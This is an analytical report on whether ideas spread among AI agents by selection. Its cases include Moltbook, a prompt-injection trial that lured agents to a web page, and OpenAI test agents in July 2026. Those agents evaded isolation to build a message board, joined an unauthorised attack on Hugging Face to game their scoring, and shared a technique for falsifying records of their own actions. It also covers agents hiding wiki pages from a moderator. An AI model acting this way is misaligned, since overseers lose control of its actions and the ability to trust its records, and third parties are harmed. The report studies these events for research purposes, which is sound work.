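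For each agent with at least three posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores more than 1. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% scored above 1.

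Li then looked for the first post to mention each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. The agents that first posted about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all scored above 1, and the agent that posted the first anti-human manifesto scored 0.88. The first agents to write "my human" and to mention a secret language had posted too little to receive a score. Because none of the six agents was clearly autonomous, Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

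Four scored authors are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Four agents picked at random from those that Li scored would have a 29% chance of including none from the autonomous group (0.735⁴) and a 14% chance of including at least three that scored above 1. Also, the first post to contain a keyword is not necessarily the ancestor of the later ones. The earliest "consciousness" post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and the nearly 10,000 later posts and comments on consciousness are unlikely to have all descended from it.

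The score can also mislead. An agent may check the site on schedule but post irregularly, because its instructions let it decide whether it has anything to say. If it posts at random on a share *q* of its visits, its expected score over a long record is √(1 − *q*), or 0.71 if it posts on half its visits and 0.95 if it posts on a tenth of them. Some agents that nobody prompted will therefore score above 1 by chance.

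Interruptions have a larger effect. Li says the January outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times he gives are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posts exactly every four hours except during the outage, with ten four-hour gaps and one 68-hour gap in its record, would score nearly 2. Unless the calculation leaves out the outage, this regular agent would look like one that a person is prompting.

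The same problem affects Li's main check of his method. When the site reopened, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% scored above 1, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents under close human control returned first. But any agent that had posted before the outage and returned early would have a long gap in its record from the outage, which could explain much of the difference.

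Zerhoudi and colleagues provide a more direct counterexample. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their 40-day study period, 99 had irregular timing. The typical gap between one agent's actions was less than four minutes, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. Nobody could have prompted these actions one by one, so fully automated accounts can be very irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues' measure differs somewhat from Li's because it includes comments and uses a threshold of 0.7.

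Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, because an owner may have written the agent's favourite subjects into its personality file. Li acknowledges that he had no posts of known origin to test the method on. He did find that irregular agents posted more promotional material and more often had owners with no followers on X, though these relationships were weak. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which they take as a sign that people ran most agents interactively. But owners who switch their computers off at night could produce the same pattern. The evidence suggests that people were heavily involved, but it can't show who was behind a particular post.

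Agents can spread a text on its own merits even if a person wrote it, just as people could spread a text written by a chatbot. Knowing who started a story therefore doesn't tell us whether agents kept it going.

### Crustafarianism

According to Li, Crustafarianism began on the evening of January 29 with the announcement "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Its author scored above 2, within Li's most irregular class. Skipped visits are unlikely to produce a score that high, though the outage or a script that posts in bursts might. Li also thinks the absurd humour and the exact number of seats suggest a human writer. That judgement is subjective, since language models readily write mock scripture.

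The contents of the Crustafarian religion don't reveal much about how it spread. The names Moltbook and OpenClaw already suggest crustaceans, which moult and have claws, to every agent on the site. Several agents could also have independently come up with something like the Crustafarian belief that memory survives through backups of SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's personality. Arbitrary details, such as the name of the religion's lobster god, Lorb, would be better evidence that agents copied ideas from each other.

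*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-spreading ideas among agents, traced a distinctive recruiting post titled "A Call to the 45 Spread the Clawspel". The post included a request that agents carry the message to Discord, Slack, Twitter and their owners' social networks, and approach other agents that asked about memory, identity or purpose. It also had a command for installing the church's files. The request to share, the advice on finding receptive readers, and the files, which software can copy exactly, should all help a text spread.

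The text hardly spread. One agent wrote most of the related posts, and other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the installation command. When the main author slowed down, the rest of the activity lasted only a little longer. *Mind Viruses* concludes that there were several attempts to start a self-spreading idea on Moltbook and that probably none succeeded. Public posts don't show whether agents installed the files without mentioning it or recruited others elsewhere. But if each agent that picked up the text had passed it on to more than one other agent on average, it should have kept spreading without its main promoter.

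Crustafarianism was also very small relative to its fame. Zhang and colleagues counted 51 subscribers and 153 posts in its community, about 0.1% of the posts in their sample. People who shared screenshots may have spread it further than agents did.

### A request that a thousand agents followed

Zenity Labs tested whether posts could get other people's agents to act. Its researchers published posts encouraging agents to visit a harmless web page that recorded each visitor's internet address. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of agents, since several agents can share an address and one agent can change addresses. Even so, the visits are much better evidence of influence than a count of similar posts, because the agents had no reason to visit the page unless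 they had come across the link.

The trial also showed that a text's content can affect the chance that agents act on it, as selection requires. In private tests with agents based on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, some kinds of post consistently drew a response and others did not. On the real site, luck mattered too. The first post received five upvotes and several comments, while a modified version received none. The researchers suspected that more agents were looking when the first appeared, since new posts dropped out of view within minutes.

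The researchers had brought many readers to the link themselves, but *R* also depends on how many of those readers recruited others. They gave three examples of agents publishing variations of their posts, but didn't count the variations or report how many further agents these reached. So the trial shows that one group could influence many agents through a feed, but it doesn't show that the message could have kept spreading after the group stopped posting. Zenity Labs found no evidence of large-scale autonomous collaboration on the site and described its activity as limited and repetitive.

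### Moltbook by autumn 2026

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. By October 1 the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified human owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). The Brazilian magazine analysed 24,538 posts, collected at four fixed times of day from the site's launch onwards. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts sampled between June and September, whereas the ten most active accounts in the early period wrote 6%. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the public limit was one post every 30 minutes.

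The subjects had also changed. References to Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% of early posts to 0.7%, and terms associated with consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%. Posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. (The first figure is far higher than the religion's share in Zhang and colleagues' data. Exame searched for keywords across all communities, and words such as "molt" and "claw" may have inflated the count if they were on its list.)

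Engineering advice may not have outcompeted religion, because ten accounts wrote half the posts and the average subject depends mainly on what those ten write about. One account that describes itself as examining the failures of agents wrote a tenth of the summer sample. If agents had stopped repeating religious texts and started repeating technical ones, the change should also appear within accounts that were active in both periods. If it came only from old accounts leaving and new ones arriving, people's decisions about which agents to run would be a better explanation. Exame's figures don't show which explanation is right.

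### What records would show selection?

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts and found that a few attracted most of the attention, as on human sites. Drift could produce this pattern without selection, so identifying selection also requires a record of what each agent could see before it wrote.

Such a record exists for a different group of agents. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit several small German wikis and used them to leave each other answers to test questions. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied the complete edit history. An agent could see the page it was editing and a list of recent edits, so the researchers could reconstruct what agents could see at each step.

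The researchers found that agents copied options roughly in proportion to how often they saw them. If two of the last ten usernames contained "Scout", about two of the next ten did too. The researchers simulated newcomers who built names from randomly chosen pieces of recent ones and invented a new piece 7% of the time. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the real data, and its most popular piece appeared 477 times, compared with 432. The simulation made no piece more attractive than another, so drift, the result of random copying, was enough to create these fashions.

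The wiki record also helps to separate copying from the models' own habits. For conventions with two competing forms, A and B, De Marzo and colleagues used the equation

*P* = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where *P* is the chance that an agent writes A, and ρ is A's share of the examples it can see. μ_A is the chance that it writes A after seeing only B, and μ_B is the reverse. For example, agents that had seen only "#4" as the name of the fourth round still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, while agents that had seen only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. The first name was an invention of the wiki's agents, whereas capitals are a habit that models bring with them.

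Selection would change the shape of this relationship. If agents were twice as likely to copy A as B when A's share was one half, they would choose A 67% of the time. A's advantage would disappear at shares of 0 and 1, because agents would see only one form. A graph of *P* against ρ would therefore bulge upwards in the middle, while a habit raises or lowers its ends. De Marzo and colleagues' equation is a straight line, with no term for such an advantage. They also plotted the conventions in three groups, and advantages for different forms could cancel out within a group. Their results show that drift can explain most of the patterns they measured, but they could have missed a small advantage for a particular phrase.

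On Moltbook, the equivalent record would list each agent's owner, the version of the instructions it was following, and the posts it downloaded before it wrote. Moltbook's servers handle every download, so Meta may have some of this information. With such a record, researchers could trace each copied text to a likely parent, group the variants into lineages, and count how many of the agents that saw each variant passed it on.

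It would take a lot of data to tell whether a request to share makes agents repost a slogan more often. Suppose that 10,000 agents see a slogan with the request and 30 repost it, while another 10,000 see it without the request and 20 repost it. If the request had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 16% of the time. With ten times as many agents and the same rates, there would be 300 reposts against 200, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. This calculation assumes that the agents act independently. If three people owned all the agents behind the 300 reposts, those reposts would provide little more evidence than three decisions.

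## What spread among OpenAI's test agents in July 2026?

The record of a group of agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 is fuller than Moltbook's public posts. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them found that they could leave messages for others, and within hours the agents had improvised a message board. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People had set the agents' tasks, but nobody asked for the messages or relayed them.

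### The investigators' data

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, so they could often follow a text from the agent that wrote it to an agent that read it and see how the reader interpreted it. To check that the record was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

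Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators noticed only much later. Nearly all the agents in the attack had run on an unreleased research model, but about 5% had run on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They also had to estimate when each action took place. Most estimates were probably within minutes, but some may be hours off, so when two agents seem to have had the same idea, it may be unclear which had it first.

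The transcripts cover only agents that came across the board, so they include no unexposed group for comparison.

### A false belief about the scoring

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that reached the answer in an unintended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this.

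The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after its first message, a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent the newcomer a file of notes and told it that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the board's term for the supposed check. The newcomer accepted this and then organised hundreds of agents in projects that would have been pointless if the belief were false. Agents also called one another "poisoned" if they had seen something they thought would make the scorer penalise them, and sometimes warned new arrivals to avoid it.

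The shared mistake is weak evidence of copying because these agents could easily have made it independently. They had access to the same published paper about the test, the source of the mistaken belief, and their instructions warned that other approaches would fail. The founder certainly passed the belief on, but the newcomer might have reached it alone an hour later. Terms such as "poisoned" are better evidence of copying than the belief itself, because neither the paper nor the instructions would obviously suggest them. One could check how often agents used these terms before they first read the board.

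The newcomer's name shows how closely copying and common cause can be mixed. Like the founder, it called itself PHASEONE, but with a different ending. The first half of the name came from the task that both agents had. The newcomer's reasoning shows that it chose the ending to distinguish itself from the founder, so the second half depended on what it had read.

Another false belief did not last. The agents' computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. Several agents then reported restarts when they had been using little memory, and the theory lost support. When another agent predicted when the next restarts would happen, the others soon pointed out that it had been wrong. Agents had much less chance to correct the belief about scoring, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Selection may have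 favoured beliefs that nobody could easily test, but two examples are too few to establish that.

### HOLD, VETO and other conventions

The agents developed a vocabulary for working together. "HOLD" meant that others should leave something alone, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and an "owner" was the agent responsible for a piece of work. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It recalled that a teammate had once waited a while before acting in a similar situation, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and went ahead. The owner later thanked it. The agent had taken the whole procedure from its teammate's example, including how long it was reasonable to wait.

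Other agents used the words without following much of the procedure. One announced that it would act unless somebody vetoed its plan, waited about 40 seconds and treated the silence as consent.

Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 messages about coordination, a category that also includes plans and assignments, but they did not trace which agent first used HOLD or VETO. Both are ordinary words that models would know from text about managing software and emergencies. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. Many agents could therefore have started using the words independently because of their training, although they would still have had to read the board to learn what was on hold.

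The investigators traced another convention, the personal mailbox, in more detail. On July 9 an agent created a place to receive messages, with "MAILBOX" in its name, and announced it on the board. It never received any. About five hours later another agent, prompted by the number of messages on the main board, created its own mailbox and named it "INBOX". The investigators think that this agent had not seen the first mailbox. The inbox gradually came into use, and about eight hours after it was created, another agent made one too. Seven minutes later, yet another agent looked at that newer inbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own, keeping the word "INBOX". This was the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found.

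Mailboxes thus had at least two independent origins and then spread at least partly by copying. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through them. Unlike a count of mailboxes, the transcripts can separate the inventions from the copies, because they show what an agent had looked at just before it acted.

A method of signing messages spread faster. On the morning of July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, an agent published a cryptographic key that others could use to confirm that a message came from it. Another 18 agents published keys in the next 2 hours and 18 minutes, and no more did so that day. Together they signed 429 messages. At least one agent had learned to trust signed messages but acted on one without checking the signature.

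Agents also began their messages with "zz". The founder may have taken this prefix from a name it happened to see. The board's usual listing was in reverse alphabetical order, so messages with the prefix appeared first, and an agent that left it out would probably have had fewer readers. Selection could act on such a feature, but here there was almost no variation to select from. The first message already had the prefix, and a check of other entries found nothing without it that looked like deliberate communication.

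### The project that nearly everyone joined

The attack on Hugging Face began as one project among several. The agents were looking for information in the company's systems about how ExploitGym was scored. About a fifth of the agents on the board were involved until the early morning of July 11, when one agent reported a success and another confirmed it. Hundreds then left other projects to join it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined, though some perhaps only briefly.

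An idea that spreads from a fifth of a population to nine-tenths of it within hours looks like a very successful replicator. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
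| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the program that they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all the agents joined because the project seemed to serve a goal they already had. The false belief about scoring had made information about the scorer seem valuable, so one text pattern had made the agents more likely to accept another. An agent that knew how the test worked would have had much less reason to join.

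The number of agents taking part also mattered. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned that "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages on the board concerned the attack, so an agent that read ten at random would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing it (0.4¹⁰). Each agent that joined and posted about the attack made it more visible to the next, so the attack could have kept spreading even if its content no longer gave it any advantage.

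### One technique and a few refusals

Agents took up only some of what they read. On July 9, one of them posted a technique for falsifying parts of the record of its own actions. At least 30 agents used it that day, and about 7% of the transcripts ultimately contained successful uses of the technique or its successors. At least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in altering their records, so many interested agents either never tried it or didn't succeed. Mistakes could end an agent's run, which may have deterred some of them. The technique also got far less publicity than the attack, so the difference between 7% and 90% doesn't measure their relative appeal.

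At least three agents seem to have managed something similar before the successful post appeared, but their versions didn't spread. One agent's run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded. The other two apparently never posted a ready-made package with instructions like the one in the successful post. This is the closest the record comes to selection among competing variants, because the versions had similar effects but differed in how easily other agents could reuse them. But there were only a handful of versions, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the earlier ones didn't spread or whether their estimated times are right.

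A few agents refused to take part in the attack. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed away. Another, quoted in *Interactive Alignment* from OpenAI's account, called it "clearly unethical" and declined. Others avoided particular actions but carried on with the rest. Participation had more chances to spread on the board than refusal did, because agents that join tend to post about what they are doing, while a refusal that an agent keeps to itself can't influence others.

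Objections sometimes overcame this disadvantage when agents used the word VETO. One agent, considering emailing a dataset's owner, asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it judged that it would be manipulative, and the first agent complied. This objection passed from one agent to another because the convention gave agents a reason to ask for objections and a way to post them.

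### When agents stopped running

The board kept messages after the agents that wrote them had ended. New agents could read a post for as long as the board existed, which means a larger *D* in the formula for *R*. Some agents used this deliberately, passing on their notes as their budgets ran out. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and picked up the earlier users' habit of signing messages.

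But a stored text has no effect until an agent reads it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the board shut them down. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, although the messages were still there. The loss of agents was not the only cause of the decline, because the agents had also failed to find what they were looking for, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining ones on July 13.

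The number of agents on the board didn't depend only on persuasion either. After three hours, 53 agents had posted, and after six, 76 had. Many more arrived on July 10 and 11 because OpenAI launched new batches. Dividing the final number of agents by the initial number would therefore give a poor estimate of *R*.

An earlier deletion provides a rough test of whether the boards themselves descended from one another. Agents had been using another board in June, and OpenAI says it erased all the messages there on July 6. Two days later, new agents started two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. The practice came back without the old text, so agents probably didn't need to read about message boards to think of making one. OpenAI researchers said their models had shown this tendency since at least May. The second board became the main one,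 attracting far more agents than the first. Wijk and colleagues don't explain why. It may have been easier to use, or it may have gained its first few active members sooner.

Files on the board also show how length affects copying when no model rewrites the text. Agents posted each file as a series of short pieces. Investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them, or 77%. The rest appeared incomplete or damaged. The decoded files averaged 138 pieces and the others 314. Longer files fail more often if every piece has to arrive, for the same reason that a longer text is harder to retell accurately. However, some of the failures may be due to the investigators' software, and an agent whose run ended halfway would have lost all the remaining pieces at once.

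### Was this cultural evolution?

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang describes these events as "memetic cultural transmission" and thinks the reports make "a strong case for memetic evolutionary dynamics". His paper is mainly about a simulation in which agents' written rules evolve, and successful agents spread their rules by copying themselves. He accepts that the July reports don't suggest that agents copied themselves whole, but argues that selection may have acted on ideas instead, as access to the board and visible successes helped some agents persuade others. He compares this to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to unrelated bacteria, sometimes spreading antibiotic resistance. His main evidence is that the founder passed on its notes and its false belief, and that its successor then recruited many others.

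He is right about transmission. The inboxes, the signatures and the founder's notes all passed from one agent to another, and in each case a transcript shows the receiving agent responding to what it had read. There is much weaker evidence that some ideas spread more because of their own features. It consists mostly of three developments that each happened once: the record-altering technique, the abandoned theory about restarts, and the rise of the attack at the expense of other projects.

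A few unusually influential agents accounted for part of the uptake. The founder's successor sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it, which suggests that the true share was between about 15% and 49%. An idea that spreads because a coordinator assigns it is like a prompt that spreads because a celebrity posts it. But only a quarter of the agents in the busiest hour gave an assignment as a reason for joining the attack, so coordinators can't explain all of the uptake.

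The agents' similarity explains more. Nearly all of them ran on one model, had the same kind of task and read the same board. If that model tends to join a promising project in these circumstances, hundreds of agents will join, but their decisions will be barely independent. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context, and suggest this was because the readers were so similar to the writers. Like Spiral seeds, these messages may have triggered ideas that the readers were ready to have anyway. The agents' similarity also makes selection hard to detect, because an idea that suits the model will appear everywhere whether or not agents copy it.

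Researchers could look for selection by comparing the two names that agents gave mailboxes. "MAILBOX" and "INBOX" mean the same thing and arose separately, and agents kept using both. For each agent that created a mailbox, researchers could calculate how often it had seen each name on earlier mailboxes. They could then use De Marzo and colleagues' method to test whether agents chose "INBOX" in proportion to how often they had seen it, or more often than that. Wijk and colleagues did not attempt this, but the board and the transcripts should contain most of the necessary data.

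### Messages on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents had also left messages on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers and one of the sites that De Marzo and colleagues later studied. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) summarises the original report by Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, who found about 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months and says that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The researchers inferred from the posts alone that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company later confirmed this. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

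The agents made about five posts per name. If each name belonged to a different agent, most agents contributed only briefly, and continuity came from the pages they left for others. But an agent could use several names or share one with other agents.

According to Willison's timeline, agents made about 13,000 of the edits in the week from June 16. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which put them last in line for deletion. The similar "zz" prefix on the July board put a message first in a list, so the two groups of agents could easily have arrived at the same odd spelling for different practical reasons.

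Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search the web for the strange names and phrases that the wiki's agents reused, and found more sites where agents had posted. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that other researchers found nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Recurring names are a good way to find agents of the same kind, but they are weaker evidence that agents on different sites had read each other's messages, because the same model may invent the same name twice. A link from one site to a page on another would be better evidence.

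## How much do platforms, costs and developers limit the spread?

The attack on Hugging Face faded after many agents stopped at once and the company locked out the rest. Most texts meet milder obstacles. Websites limit how often an account can post, developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and owners tire of paying for agents that chat. These are all friction, meaning anything that makes a copy harder or more expensive to pass on. *R* is the product of readers per day (*c*), uptake (*p*) and days active (*D*), so one can compare obstacles by which factor each one lowers and by how much.

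### How much friction is enough?

A text with an *R* of 1.2 stops spreading if any one of the three factors falls by more than a sixth, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. For example, *R* would fall to 0.96 if a platform hid one post in five, or if owners switched their agents off after four days instead of five. In general, the total cut has to exceed 1 − 1/*R*. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the share of a population that must be immune to stop a disease.

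| *R* without friction | Cut needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |

Small cuts to separate factors multiply, so together they can stop a text that barely spreads, but they only slightly delay a very contagious one. If each of the three factors falls by 10%, *R* falls by 27%. This takes a text with an *R* of 1.2 down to 0.87, which stops it. A text with an *R* of 4 falls only to 2.9, and would then need about nine generations instead of about seven to grow from one host to 10,000.

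A text with an *R* below 1 persists if people or models keep reintroducing it. Each introduction leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) hosts, counting the first, which is ten hosts at an *R* of 0.9 and two at 0.5. Adding friction is therefore still useful after *R* has fallen below 1, because it reduces the number of hosts per introduction.

### Limits on posting

Rate limits, moderation and filters lower *c*. According to Implexa's copy of Moltbook's instructions, an established account can post once every 30 minutes (48 posts a day) and a new one once every two hours (12 a day). That copy limits comments to 50 a day, but Smithery's *Moltbook* gives a limit of 50 an hour, or up to 1,200 a day. The copies may come from different versions of the rules. If a text spreads through comments, the difference could change *c* by a factor of 24.

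These limits apply to accounts, so an owner with 88 agents could still publish more than 4,000 posts a day. Enforcement also seems to have been uneven, since Exame found three accounts posting about ten times as often as the public limit allowed. Moltbook's limits on first-day agents cut their average number of actions by 88%. If all hosts were new accounts and exposure fell in proportion, that would stop the spread of any text with an *R* below about 8. However, these limits end after an account's first day.

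A posting limit can also strengthen selection. An agent without a limit may repeat everything it reads, while one limited to 48 posts a day has to leave some of it out. If it chooses by content, the limit reduces the total number of copies but increases the advantage of the texts the agent prefers.

Moltbook may also keep a comment hidden until the agent solves a maths challenge, according to a copy of its instructions on skills.cat. The challenge probably hinders simple scripts more than language models.

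A filter that blocks exact duplicates could have removed up to a third of Moltbook's early messages. It would also make agents reword what they repeat, and long texts don't survive rewording well. But if it blocks only exact duplicates, agents can get past it by changing one character.

Reddit moderators reduced exposure to Spiral posts in 2025 without reducing the amount of posting. When they removed the posts, users often moved to the tiny forums described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Having fewer readers would have lowered *R* considerably, though the few subscribers to those forums were probably more receptive than the average Reddit user.

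### Training models to resist

Training against prompt injection lowers *p*. OpenAI claims in *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about its attacker model, that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. If a text spreads only through injections like those in the benchmark, a sixfold drop in uptake would stop it as long as its *R* was below 6. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, a host would have to show an injection to 2,000 new readers, on average, to infect one.

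This figure is probably too optimistic for text on a feed. GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model was tested against an attacker it had already trained against. OpenAI says that training attackers further has found new threats that work on existing models. An agent that reads a forum post is also closer to OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, which involve browsing and developer tools. The latest models score above 97% on several of these tests. At a failure rate just under 3%, an injection would spread if each host had about 34 readers and each success produced a copy.

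Resistance to injection also doesn't apply to texts that agents repeat for other reasons. Most agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without being tricked, because it seemed to serve their existing goals. OpenAI reports that its training did not make GPT-5.6 refuse legitimate requests more often, so a harmless-looking request to keep a line in a file should still work.

Differences between models lower *p* as well. A text that works on only half the agents that see it has half the *R* it would have if they all ran on a suitable model. Lopez showed several models a message made of emoji and mathematical symbols, of the kind that Spiral Personas wrote. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 found themes of freedom and transformation in it. Claude Sonnet 4 said it had no meaning, and Kimi-K2 turned it into advice on taking notes and keeping ideas fresh. This was an informal test of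 one message, but it suggests that such symbols would lose much of their meaning when passed between different companies' models.

### Forgetting, bills and shutdowns

An agent stops passing on a text when it no longer has the text or stops running. In the earlier example, where five hosts in 100 saved a text for 60 days, *R* was about 1.6. If the owners of those five hosts cleared the memory files every ten days, the average *D* would fall from about four days to a day and a half, and *R* would fall to about 0.6. Owners would need to clear only a few files because a few hosts do most of the copying.

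Owners also pay for the tokens that their agents read and write. A text that makes an agent post constantly raises the bill and gives the owner a reason to switch the agent off. Suppose that one version of a text reaches 200 new readers a day but the owner notices and switches the agent off after two days, while a second version reaches ten a day for 60 days. The first version reaches 400 readers and the second reaches 600. *Persona Parasitology* describes a similar trade-off among parasites, which can spread faster by taking more from a host but may kill it before they have spread. Costs could therefore favour texts that agents repeat in moderation, which are harder to notice.

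### How the persona wave of 2025 ended

The Spiral Personas are the best-known case of a developer apparently stopping a text pattern. According to the researchers who had an "awakened" persona help train its successor, OpenAI first trained its models not to support such personas, then rerouted suspicious conversations to another model, and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat interface despite protests. OpenAI has confirmed that it took steps of all three kinds, but it gives different reasons and describes a more complicated order.

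OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The company's *Helping people when they need it most* claims that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, after paying users complained.

Next, on September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had chosen. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying on September 28 that the company was testing a system that rerouted individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics. Many conversations with a Spiral Persona would presumably have qualified, but Turley did not say that the system checked for personas.

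In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described further training of GPT-5 to avoid affirming delusional beliefs or encouraging emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the new version met OpenAI's standard 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August 15 version. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Such training should make a model less likely to play an awakened being that needs its user's help. But the statement doesn't mention such personas, so it doesn't confirm that OpenAI trained against them specifically.

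OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million in 2025, so 0.1% could still be 190,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations then moved to newer models, so a persona's text could remain after the weights that had produced it were gone.

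Lopez noticed the decline in August, before the rerouting and the October training. She wrote soon after noticing it, so we can't tell from her records what those later steps achieved. The temporary loss of GPT-4o and the change of default model are more likely explanations for the decline, though she also found new cases that seemed to have begun after August 7.

If losing GPT-4o caused the decline, it may have done so by reducing the number of Spiral Personas that appeared unprompted, without lowering *R*. Lopez thought that GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced them unprompted, but about half of the seeds she tried still worked on GPT-5. Suppose that GPT-4o had been producing 1,000 unprompted personas a month and that each persona led to an average of 0.5 new ones, so that *R* was 0.5. Each month's 1,000 would eventually account for 2,000 cases, including themselves. If a change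 of model cut the unprompted personas to 50 a month, that total would fall to 100, even though *R* was still 0.5.

### Could the suppression have failed?

The same researchers argue that the suppression might have failed if any one of three conditions had been missing. OpenAI fully controlled GPT-4o's weights and the hardware it ran on, OpenAI was willing to act against the personas, and other developers didn't offer them a refuge.

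OpenAI could change or withdraw the model for every ChatGPT user at once, but its willingness to do so was less certain. It brought GPT-4o back in August because customers asked for it, and many of the people who had bonded with personas presumably wanted it back. Users who become attached to a persona can make it harder for the company to suppress that persona, whether or not the persona encourages them to protest.

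Lopez found that users often moved the personas to other companies' models, often at the persona's suggestion, and that most large models could keep them going. The researchers say the transferred personas generally weren't very faithful to the originals, because a persona depends on the model's weights as well as the prompt. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available through its API, the paid service that lets programmers use a model in their own software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported three days before the February retirement that some users were already making replacements.

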